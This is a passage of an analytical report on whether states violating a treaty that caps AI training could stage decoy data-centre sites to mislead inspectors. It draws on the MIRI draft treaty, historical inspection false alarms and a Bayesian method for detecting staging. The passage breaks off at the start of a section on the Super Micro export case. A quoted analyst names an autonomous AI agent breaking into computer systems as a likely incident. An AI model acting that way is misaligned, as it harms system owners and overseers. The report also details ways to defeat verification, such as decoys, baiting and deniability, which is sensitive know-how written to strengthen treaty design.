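# Whether staged suspicious activity would backfire on a state violating an AI treaty

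## The tactic, the treaty it would target and the two opposing views

A treaty limiting AI development would commit states not to build the most powerful AI systems. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted texts for one, because many of them fear that people could lose control of AI far more capable than they are, and because no government will hold back for long if it suspects that a rival is not doing the same. Each party would want evidence that the others were complying. Inspectors and intelligence services would have to supply it, much as they do for nuclear and chemical weapons, and a government that meant to cheat would have good reason to undermine their work.

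A state violating an AI treaty could stage activity that looks like a possible violation while the real violation goes on somewhere else. Inspectors would spend a visit on the wrong building, and the government that sent them there would look careless or hostile. One view is that the tactic would backfire on the cheating state, while the opposing view is that it would often succeed, because recognizing the deception is hard and getting governments to agree on a response is harder.

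### What such a treaty could limit, and how anyone would check

Developers train an AI model by running many chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic it uses. Treaty drafters concentrate on computing power because it is the part of AI development that outsiders can see. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work takes thousands of them. A treaty could therefore cap the size of a training run and require states to declare every large cluster of chips. Their proposal also restricts research on better algorithms, but checking compliance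 with that restriction depends on interviews and whistleblowers.

Verification starts with declarations, in which each state lists its clusters and what it runs on them. Governments can lie in their declarations, so states also use national technical means, which are their own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence. These can show a new building, its cooling plant and its power line, but they reveal little about what the chips inside compute. At declared sites, inspectors can find that out through routine visits and the instruments they leave behind.

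Inspectors have no standing right to enter an undeclared site. They need a challenge inspection, which a party to the treaty can request for a site it suspects. Someone first has to judge that the site looks suspicious and persuade others of it, and staged activity is meant to make that judgement less reliable.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The most convenient text for testing the tactic is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The drafters say they are not experts in international law and call their numbers best guesses. No government has negotiated over the text, but it is specific enough to show where staged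 activity would have an effect.

The MIRI draft treaty would ban states from developing artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A new International Superintelligence Agency would check compliance. All parties would sit in its conference, and a technical secretariat would do the monitoring. A 15-member Executive Council would make the decisions most relevant to this report, voting by majority on challenge inspections.

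The ban on training begins at 1e24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. A state must report any run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP before it starts and hand over the training code. Smaller runs are free of oversight. Further training of an existing model has a lower ceiling, 1e23 FLOP. Developers already exceed these limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4e24 FLOP to train.

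The hardware rules apply to clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the draft uses as its unit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state must move all such clusters into declared facilities and register the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where it has them. It must then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. At the draft's figure of 990 trillion operations a second per chip, 16 H100s would need two years at full speed to reach the training ban's threshold of 1e24 FLOP, so a state can hardly break the ban in a reasonable time without also hiding a cluster that it had to declare.

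At declared sites the agency would watch continuously, with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and it could rerun declared work on its own machines to see whether the results match. Suspected sites fall under the challenge procedure:

- The agency needs "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, and the Council must approve the visit.
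- The inspected state must give access within 24 hours. Meanwhile officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
- The inspected state and the state that asked for the visit both have to accept the members of the team.
- The agency may carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in any one state's territory, a limit that the Council can change.

A government with a doubt can also begin more quietly by notifying the other state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the drafters call protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

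MIRI's technical governance team published its own version of the agreement in November 2025, in the report by Scher and colleagues. It sets the same limits of 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP as the version on the book's website, but its council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and may admit others later. The website version gives seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and to ten elected states. If the accused state were one of the two founders in MIRI's version, or a close ally of one, half the council would have an interest in the verdict from the outset.

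### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No treaty in force today limits AI training runs or requires states to declare their chips. The closest thing to a negotiation is a conversation between the United States and China on a much narrower subject.

The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI".

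The channel is for accidents and alarms. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, and that the two sides would still have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The published wording does not give either government a right to inspect the other's data centres.

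Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), says Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention a treaty or the incident channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

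The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue gets under way") that the next round of the AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still treated it as forthcoming on 24 November. Neither account covers the meeting itself, so whether it took place that day and what came of it remain unconfirmed. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian expected the two sides to discuss how to define a serious risk, which incidents each must report, and how to treat a side that fails to report. Agreement on the last point would matter here because it would create a duty that one government could accuse the other of breaking.

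A full AI treaty looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Evidence on staged suspicious activity therefore has to come from draft texts, the history of arms control and the enforcement of chip export controls.

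### Decoys, baiting and false compliance displays

A decoy is a site or object that a state builds or equips to look like a prohibited one, which may lead inspectors to raise a false alarm. For an AI treaty, that would usually mean a building that resembles a data centre to a satellite analyst. Baiting is staging meant to provoke an accusation that will prove false. A decoy can serve as bait, but so can a misleading document or a rumour. In a false compliance display, the state shows inspectors objects that make a violation look like compliance, such as a declared cluster that appears to run only permitted work, so they may fail to raise an alarm.

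Staging suspicious activity can serve two aims. A state may want to use up inspections, which requires no publicity, only sites that look suspicious enough to absorb visits and analysts' time. Or it may want to discredit its accusers so that other governments listen to them less in later votes. This requires a known accuser and an audience. A government that raises its doubts quietly, through the clarification procedure, gives the state little chance to discredit it, but may still lose days looking into the staged activity.

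In a hypothetical case, State A has joined a treaty like the MIRI draft but hides a cluster of 1,000 H100-class chips, worth about $31 million at the drafters' 2025 price. The cluster is over sixty times the size at which it must be declared. It would pass 1e24 FLOP in about 12 days at full speed, or in a little over three weeks at half speed, which is more realistic. Meanwhile, State A stages suspicious activity at several other sites on its territory, all owned by private companies with no open tie to the government. State B, a rival with good satellites, notices some of these sites and has to decide whether to request an inspection.

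State B can check several staged sites without reaching the limit of 20 inspections a year. If there are five staged sites and the hidden cluster is also on State B's list, six visits cover everything, and inspectors who chose at random would reach the cluster on the third or fourth visit on average. State A still gains time, and a month may be all that its training run needs. It also benefits because two or three inspections that find no violation make the Council less willing to approve the next request. If the cluster is not on State B's list, even 20 visits may miss it.

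### Why staging might backfire, and why it might not

Those who expect staging to hurt State A argue that it would reveal intent. A government that has too many chips can plead a counting error or blame a rogue company, but it will struggle to explain a site that was fitted out to resemble a data centre and never had any other use. Once State B can show what the site was for, it has proof of bad faith that the hidden cluster alone might never have supplied, and every member of the Council will reconsider State A's earlier assurances in that light. Staging also adds witnesses, because contractors, guards and suppliers all know something about it, and the MIRI draft offers such people confidential channels, protection from reprisals and asylum.

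State A could also be accused of breaking a cooperation clause, meaning a duty to help verification, or at least not to obstruct or mislead it. (The closest wording in the draft is a ban on deliberate concealment from national technical means.) The Council could respond with more inspections, closer monitoring or the removal of hardware. The staged activity could also lead rivals to use force before they discovered it was staged. The draft allows a state to take protective action, including force as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of prohibited development.

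The opposing case is that inspectors would find only a hall without AI chips, which would not amount to exposure, the point at which others can show that the activity was staged. A half-finished building with a large power supply has many innocent explanations. If suspicion grows, State A can fall back on plausible deniability, disowning the act because proof of its role is missing or contestable. The owners are private, and the government claims to be as surprised as anyone. State B is embarrassed immediately, while State A's punishment depends on later decisions by other governments, some of which trade with State A, distrust State B or follow the lead of a patron, a powerful state that shields the accused from findings and penalties.

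Delay helps State A more than it would have helped a Cold War government with a forbidden missile, because the missile has to stay somewhere and inspectors may still find it a year later. A trained model is a file, so State A can copy it and break up the cluster long before the Council finishes arguing. State A might therefore accept even certain exposure if it came eight months late.

The two camps hardly differ on what exposed staging would prove. Their quarrel is over how often matters get that far. For the tactic to backfire through the treaty's own machinery, five things have to happen:

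1. Exposure: others can show that someone staged the activity, and not merely that the site held no violation.
2. Attribution: they can tie the staging to State A's government, past the companies that own the sites.
3. A breached obligation: the staging violates something that State A agreed to. An empty hall exceeds no limit on chips, so the breach has to lie in another clause.
4. A collective finding: the other parties jointly conclude that State A broke the treaty.
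5. A consequence that hurts: State A loses more from the response than it gained from the staging.

Each of these steps can be likely while the whole sequence is unlikely. If every step had an 80% chance once the previous ones had happened, State A would still escape about two times in three. But this calculation somewhat overstates State A's chances of escaping. State B does not need the Council's permission to tighten its own export controls or share what it knows with allies, and it might do both as soon as it was privately convinced of who was behind the sites. Even without a finding, exposure can also prompt other intelligence services to look more closely at State A, which would make its cluster harder to hide.

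## What an accuser loses when an inspection finds nothing

Baiting exploits the time between State B's embarrassment and any proof of who set up the empty hall. State B's analysts see something alarming, its ministers publicly accuse State A, and inspectors find nothing. State A demands an apology, and perhaps money. The next time the analysts see something alarming, the ministers hesitate, as do the governments whose support they need. An apology does State B little harm. State A cares most about the hesitation, because a government that has stopped making accusations will not send anyone to look for the hidden cluster.

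Inspections found nothing to support two American accusations in the 1990s, one against China and the other against North Korea. Nobody has established that either country was deliberately baiting the United States. The cases still show what an accuser loses, because the embarrassment is much the same whether the other side laid a trap or the accuser's analysts made a mistake.

### The Yinhe, 1993

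In late July 1993 American intelligence reported that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, a China analyst at the State Department at the time, recalled in an oral history excerpted in van Heijst's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018) that he and his colleagues thought the information was "solid gold". It went straight into the president's daily intelligence briefing. Someone asked whether the Chinese were setting them up, and the CIA worried that China would get rid of the evidence if the Americans revealed what they knew.

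According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, American diplomats first quietly asked China to turn the Yinhe around. In early August China made the dispute public, denied the charge and accused the United States of bullying. American warships and aircraft then followed the ship around the Persian Gulf. China at first refused an inspection, then agreed to one in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials led it, joined by Chinese officials and advised by American experts. The inspectors opened the suspect container first and found toys and ballpoint pens. They then checked the ship's 600 or so containers and found neither of the two chemicals.

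The State Department admitted this on a Saturday. By Sunday China was demanding a formal apology and $13 million in damages. Its larger aim was to use the error about the ship to cast doubt on another US accusation, that China had sent parts of M-11 missiles to Pakistan. The United States had recently imposed trade sanctions over those alleged shipments. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* noted that Chinese officials took care to describe both accusations in the same words. They also hoped to help Beijing's bid for the 2000 Olympics, which lost to Sydney later that month.

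The United States called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. One senior official said he did not care whether the chemicals had been on board, because other countries would notice that his government acted on such reports. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, also defended acting on credible information, but he feared that the affair would make everyone "super-cautious".

Tkacik said his colleagues never worked out whether China had set them up or a container had simply missed the ship. A few months later, the Stanford University News Service published a more detailed account from Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, in *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says*. According to Hua, the chemicals were on the original loading list, but Chinese customs stopped them. He said Beijing had learned of the shipment only by intercepting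 an American agent's report, and assumed the agent would send a correction. Hua denied that China had planned a sting.

His sources were unnamed contacts in China, so the account is weak evidence by itself. But it fits what some American officials privately believed, that the chemicals had been in the cargo at the start. If Hua was right, the original report was accurate at first but went out of date, and China had read it and could have guessed why the Americans were so sure. A government in that position can embarrass its accuser by leaving the mistake uncorrected, without staging anything.

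### Kumchang-ri, 1999 and 2000

The United States was suspicious of a huge set of tunnels at Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometres from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. A hidden reactor would have broken the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal with the United States under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium programme. Satellite photographs showed tunnels and pipelines, and according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the military crew that had built Yongbyon was working there. Some analysts thought the amount of excavated soil pointed to a space big enough for a reactor, which nearby dams could cool.

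American officials gave inconsistent accounts of how strong this evidence was. In November 1998 the US envoy Charles Kartman spoke of "compelling evidence" of nuclear activity, as The Independent reported in *Koreans refuse access to `reactor'*. Days later the State Department's spokesman conceded that the United States had no conclusive evidence of the site's purpose, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 25 November, 1998* (1998). Kenneth Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, had already argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* (1998) that members of the intelligence community leaked the story to influence the policy debate.

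North Korea said it had no duty to open the site but would allow one visit if the Americans paid for their "groundless" accusation. It reportedly wanted as much as $300 million if the suspicions proved unfounded, which the United States refused to pay. A government that knew its tunnels were empty could make that offer without risk, and an accuser who accepted such terms would give other states a reason to build decoys.

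The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999. In their *U.S.-DPRK Joint Press Statement* (1999), North Korea "decided" to invite an American delegation, with further visits to follow, and the United States "decided" to take a step to improve relations. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, that step was a project to grow more potatoes. Officially, American food aid was unrelated to the tunnels, but the Arms Control Association reported during the negotiations that officials speaking on background had connected the two. According to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the first inspection, worth about $300 million, which was the sum it had first asked for.

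Fourteen Americans visited in May 1999 and spent two days underground, measuring and filming. The State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes tunnels that were mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The department concluded that the site did not violate the Agreed Framework. It was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, although FAS's *Kumchangni* records the caveat that substantial modifications could change that. A second team visited in May 2000 and found the same empty tunnels, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

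Henry Sokolski, a non-proliferation specialist, objected before the first visit that North Korea had had almost a year to "clean out" the site (CBS News, 1999). The bare rock weakens his objection, because it is much harder to make a finished plant look as though nobody had ever started it than to remove some machines. But an inspection that finds nothing applies only to the place inspectors saw. *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) identifies a probable test site for nuclear weapons components one kilometre from the tunnels. Another group had interpreted the same buildings as a missile site. The earliest satellite image the paper cites dates from 2010, so there may have been nothing there in 1999.

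North Korea profited, but that does not prove it dug the tunnels as bait. The National Interest's *U.S. Failures in North Korea* suggests a simpler explanation, that American analysts tended to assume the worst. The precedent may have done more lasting damage. Benjamin Gilman, a Republican who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, supported the visit but worried that "rogue nations" would start charging for proof that they were keeping their agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

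### A false alarm that outsiders corrected

On 16 August 1997, seismometers picked up a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic nuclear test site. CIA analysts told senior officials that it was a nuclear explosion. RFE/RL reported that Russia, which had pledged not to test, denied this and demanded an apology. The suspicion was understandable, because there was activity at the test site around the same time. Russia said this activity was subcritical testing, which stops short of a self-sustaining chain reaction and which the rules allowed.

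Norwegian seismologists quickly located the tremor under the Kara Sea, at least 100 kilometres from the test site (Ringdal et al., 1997). A separate study, *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event*, reached a similar result by comparing the arrival times of faster and slower seismic waves at two stations. A small aftershock also occurred at the same spot, which is typical of an earthquake.

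Even so, the US government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). In November, a panel of outside experts convened by the CIA's director found that the tremor "was not nuclear", but the CIA's statement left open whether it was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. The Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* called this an evasion that made the monitoring network look less capable than it was. Some officials and scientists quoted in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* blamed the delay partly on reluctance to admit a mistake.

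The data that cleared Russia of the charge came from seismic stations that neither it nor the United States controlled, so Russia did not have to open its military site at Novaya Zemlya and the United States did not have to reveal an intelligence source. An AI treaty would have no equivalent for a suspected data centre, since independent analysts could not tell from commercial satellite pictures what the chips were computing.

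### Rules against abusive requests

Governments that accept intrusive inspections want protection against harassment, so treaties include penalties for frivolous requests. A baiting state could try to use them.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any party can request a challenge inspection. The requesting state must say what it is worried about and why, and must refrain from unfounded requests. The convention's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. After the inspection, the Council reviews the report and considers whether the inspected state broke the rules and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it examines whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost.

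Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, is harsher. If the treaty's council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, the council can charge the requesting state for the preparations and temporarily suspend its rights to request inspections and sit on the council. The council must also consider possible abuse after a completed inspection, but the treaty ties those penalties to rejected requests and inspections ended early.

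State A would have no reason to block the visit to its staged site, because it wants the inspectors to find nothing. It would then ask the council to rule that State B had abused its right to request inspections. Even if that complaint failed, it would be useful if State B later asked to see the building with the real cluster, since State A could tell the council that State B's earlier accusation had turned up nothing. Under the MIRI draft treaty, State A could argue that State B's information no longer counted as "credible".

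The complaint should fail on its merits. Neither treaty treats an empty finding as proof of abuse, and a request can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. Good staging even helps State B here, because the more a hall resembles a data centre, the more reasonable it was to ask to inspect it. But State B has to show what it saw. Satellite pictures are easy to share, but intercepted messages and information from human sources are not. In 1993 the State Department could say only that its information about the Yinhe came from "a number of credible sources".

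Any prediction of how a council would rule is a guess. No state had used the chemical convention's challenge procedure by April 2018, when a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. Drafters of an AI treaty could make rulings more predictable by stating that abuse depends on what the requesting state knew when it asked, and by letting that state show sensitive evidence to the secretariat confidentially.

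### Whether anyone believes the next accusation

The main evidence that an empty finding does lasting harm is the Yinhe case. Tkacik recalled that whenever the United States later claimed to have intelligence about Chinese exports, China brought up the ship and refused to listen. Hua said other Asian countries joined in criticising the Americans. But China was the accused, and it was already denying the missile sales before anyone opened a container. A state that stages suspicious activity needs to change the minds of governments with no stake in the dispute. The other Asian countries' criticism of how the United States handled the ship does not show that they disbelieved its next claim.

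Kumchang-ri allows a better test, because the United States later accused the same country again. In October 2002, after inspectors had visited the tunnels twice and found nothing, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium. Selig Harrison, an American journalist who doubted the new charge, complained in *Did North Korea Cheat?* that most observers had accepted it at face value, even though many people already recognised that the same administration had misrepresented its intelligence on Iraq. Harrison wanted his readers to be more sceptical, so he had no motive to exaggerate how widely the accusation was believed.

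However, observers had more to go on than the word of the United States. North Korea reportedly confirmed the programme when the Americans raised it and only later denied it, blaming a translation error, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Later events also supported the core of the charge. American intelligence had expected an enrichment plant too early, but North Korea does now enrich uranium. In June 2026 its state media showed Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges in a new plant, as Davenport (2026) reports in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*.

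The United States also kept making accusations. It confronted Russia four years after the Yinhe inspection and North Korea a year after that. The Los Angeles Times' *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy* (1993) called the affair keenly embarrassing but argued that efforts to stop such sales should continue. Gates may still have been partly right, since nobody can count the accusations that officials decided not to make.

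So one empty finding probably does not ruin an accuser's credibility, at least if the accuser is the United States. It had allies and a large intelligence service, and it was accusing governments that many others already distrusted. If a smaller state with one or two satellites made a second accusation, other states might ignore it. These cases also provide little evidence about repeated failures. If State A staged activity at several sites, a third empty finding in one year might do far more damage than the first.

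### Inspecting without accusing

A government that has accused nobody loses little when an inspection finds nothing, so one way to limit the loss is to treat visits to undeclared sites as routine clarification.

The Kumchang-ri agreement was an improvised version of this. North Korea issued an invitation and the Americans came to "remove concerns", so neither government had to admit anything. The team got good access, and when the tunnels proved empty, the State Department thanked North Korea for its cooperation. But the Americans had already voiced their suspicions in public, and they got inside about nine months after first pressing for access, while State A's hidden cluster would need about three weeks.

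Hua similarly argued that the United States should have raised the Yinhe matter privately. According to the Los Angeles Times, it did, and China made the dispute public. An accuser cannot keep a dispute private if the accused wants it public, and third parties may leak it too. Tkacik recalled that someone, probably in Singapore, told the press about a cargo list that seemed to support the American claim. A private approach also gives the accused time to remove evidence, as the CIA feared in 1993.

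A treaty's clarification procedures can deal with some of this if they are fast. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a party ask the Executive Council to clarify an ambiguous situation, but the Council must tell all the other parties about the request. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or sooner if the matter is urgent, the party can ask for a special session of all the parties. The MIRI draft treaty's deadlines of a few days are better suited to a violation that may be over within a month.

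Drafters could go further and require every party to accept a fixed number of visits to undeclared sites each year. The secretariat would pick some of the sites by lot and others from confidential tips, and it would announce them all in the same words. State A would then not know whether State B had asked for a particular visit, so it could not embarrass State B if inspectors found nothing. Staged sites would still use up inspectors' time, and they might use up more of it, because State B would pass on weaker suspicions if it risked nothing by doing so. Governments would also have to open military and commercial buildings that nobody suspects, which many would resist. If State A refused a visit, State B would have to accuse it openly, but it could cite the refusal as well as its satellite pictures.

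## Telling a staged site from an innocent one

Suppose inspectors enter one of State A's suspicious buildings and find a large hall with a strong power supply, cooling equipment and no AI chips. State B believes that State A staged the site. To convince other governments, State B has to show that staging explains the hall better than the ordinary reasons companies build data centres and then leave them empty. Those reasons are common enough that an empty hall by itself is very weak evidence of staging.

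### Why data centres stand empty

China had a glut of AI data centres in 2025. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused* (2025) that developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. She cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. Investors had expected many companies to train large models, but most of those companies soon gave up. Many of the centres were also in remote provinces, where the cheap electricity suits training but users are too far away for models that have to answer quickly.

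In July 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese data centres were running at 20% to 30% of capacity and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus. It also counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. That November, citing unnamed sources, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel orders for them. An inspector who visited one of those buildings might find recently emptied racks and could easily suspect a cover-up.

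These reports are more than a year old, and growing demand for AI may have filled some of the buildings since. An underused building also still contains chips, and under the MIRI draft treaty a state would have to declare any large cluster of them, even an idle one. The cancelled and half-finished projects are a closer match for State A's halls.

Delays are common outside China too. In 2026 Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers, reported lower sales than in the previous quarter because some customers' sites were not ready, according to MarketBeat. A hall may also hold computers for cloud storage or cryptocurrency mining, which need a lot of power and cooling and which a satellite analyst may struggle to distinguish from those used for AI.

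Some empty halls are part of frauds that have nothing to do with a treaty. Chen described developers who used data-centre projects to get cheap land, government-backed loans or subsidised electricity that they could resell. The owner of such a hall may have invented its business plan and may lie to inspectors, but only to protect the subsidy. State B therefore has to rule out both business failure and ordinary fraud, and evidence against business failure may be useless for ruling out fraud.

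### Evidence that points to staging

Research on AI verification mostly concerns how to find hidden chips or training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected state: satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which require access. The last two rely on the chips themselves to report their location or activity.

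State B can use much of the same information to assess whether anyone ever meant to operate the building. The last two methods don't help here because they rely on data from chips, and an empty hall has no chips.

Investigators could start with records of what the site was for. A company that wants a working data centre has to deal with an electricity supplier, lenders, chip sellers and future customers, often years before it opens. If the project fails, those outsiders still have records such as loan agreements, cancelled orders or letters withdrawing from a deal. A state would struggle to pass off a site as a failed business if nobody had ever asked for a price on chips or looked for a customer.

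Outsiders' records are better evidence than the owner's, which the owner can forge. Focus Taiwan reports that prosecutors in Taiwan accuse a group of ordering 130 advanced AI servers for a telecoms company's site while hiding that the site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them. The sellers' own rules required staff to inspect the site for any order of more than eight servers. State B would look for the opposite mismatch, a building with plenty of power and no trace of an order for servers. State A may control its electricity company and its banks, but foreign chip suppliers and customs offices are harder for it to influence.

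Spending without use is weaker evidence, because every failed data centre has cost somebody money. The owner's later behaviour is more informative. An owner in trouble usually tries to sell the building, find a tenant or cut the bills. If the owner instead keeps paying for guards and electricity for a year, the building may have some other purpose. Inspectors could check payrolls, electricity bills and sale listings. But a fraudster waiting for the next subsidy payment would also keep paying, and so might a state-owned company whose managers do not want to admit a loss.

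Timing can distinguish a staged site from a failed project or a subsidy fraud, because bankrupt developers and subsidy cheats have no reason to plan their activity around inspections. Satellite archives show when construction started and when lorries came and went. A building begun two years before the treaty negotiations was probably not bait. State A would look much more suspicious if several quiet sites became busy in the week after State B first asked about the hidden cluster.

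Innocent owners also react to inspectors by tidying up, locking away trade secrets and calling their lawyers. But they have good reason to make a site look less suspicious before a visit, so activity that makes it look more suspicious is harder to explain innocently. Such activity counts as evidence of staging only if State A knew what State B was planning. That would be easy to show if State B had sent a formal notice, and difficult if State A could only have learned of the plan through a leak.

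Similarities between sites can be misleading evidence of staging. If the same contractor fitted out five empty halls and the same lender paid for them, one person may have planned them all. But a government subsidy programme produces the same pattern, with similar buildings going up in many towns and failing for the same reason. State B also picked these sites for inspection because they looked alike from above, so some of the resemblance comes from its own selection. It should compare them with unfinished data centres it never suspected. If those also share a contractor and lender, the pattern is weak evidence of staging.

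Insiders can give a direct account of what the site was for, which the other evidence lacks. A contractor might say that the client never asked for the cooling system to work. But insiders may be repeating gossip or acting on a grudge, and State A could send State B a false witness as part of the bait. Their testimony is most useful when it leads to evidence that others can check, such as an invoice or a dated message.

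### How far two clues should change a judgement

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such clues. It starts with the odds of staging before any clue, and each clue multiplies those odds by how much likelier it is at a staged site than at an innocent one. (Innocent here means only that nobody arranged the site to mislead inspectors, so it includes the subsidy frauds.)

Suppose 5% of the empty halls inspectors visit are staged. This figure is invented because nobody has measured the real one. The odds that a given hall is staged are then 1 to 19. A clue that is ten times as likely at a staged site as at an innocent one raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises them to 100 to 19, or about 84%.

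The table below repeats the calculation with counts of buildings, which are easier to follow. It assumes that inspectors have visited 2,000 empty halls, and that each clue appears at half of the staged sites and at one in 20 of the innocent ones.

| Halls that remain | Staged | Innocent | Share staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All empty halls | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Halls with the first clue | 50 | 95 | 34% |
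| Halls with both clues, if the clues are independent | 25 | about 5 | 84% |
| Halls with both clues, if a quarter of the innocent halls with the first also have the second | 25 | about 24 | 51% |
| Halls with both clues, if half of the innocent halls with the first also have the second | 25 | about 48 | 34% |

The last two rows show clues that are not independent. Suppose the first clue is that nobody ordered chips and the second is that nobody looked for customers. An owner who went bankrupt early would have done neither, so innocent halls with the first clue will often have the second as well. In the last row, once the first clue is present, the second is just as common at innocent halls as at staged ones, so it adds nothing. State B would be badly overconfident if it multiplied by ten again. The same error is easy to make when two intelligence agencies report the same thing from the same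 informant.

So State B should look for clues that could not easily share an innocent cause. A missing chip order and a burst of activity just before an inspection are a better pair than two gaps in the same company's files, because bankruptcy could explain both gaps, whereas it could explain the missing order but not the activity.

The result also depends on the starting chance that a site is staged. With two independent clues, a starting chance of 1% rises to only about 50%, while one of 20% rises to 96%. The more data centres a country has sitting empty for commercial reasons, as China does, the smaller the share of empty ones that are staged, and the more evidence State B needs to conclude that any one of them is. A state with many idle data centres could therefore stage suspicious activity with less risk of exposure than a state where almost every data centre is full.

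Analysts can also mistake an innocent hall for a staged one by searching for too many clues. If they check ten independent clues, each present at one in 20 innocent halls, about 40% of innocent halls will show at least one. Inspectors can guard against this by writing down before the visit which clues they will look for, and by counting the absence of a clue as evidence against staging. With the figures in the table, failing to find the first clue should lower the chance of staging from 5% to a little under 3%.

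How much certainty State B needs depends on what it wants to do. A one-in-three chance could justify a quiet request for the building's electricity records. If State B made public accusations at 84% certainty, about one in six would be false, and State A would want to publicise the mistake.

### The Super Micro case

American investigators obtained much of this evidence in a criminal case about AI servers. US rules forbid selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China without a licence. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three people linked to Super Micro of sending servers with those chips to China. The three were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

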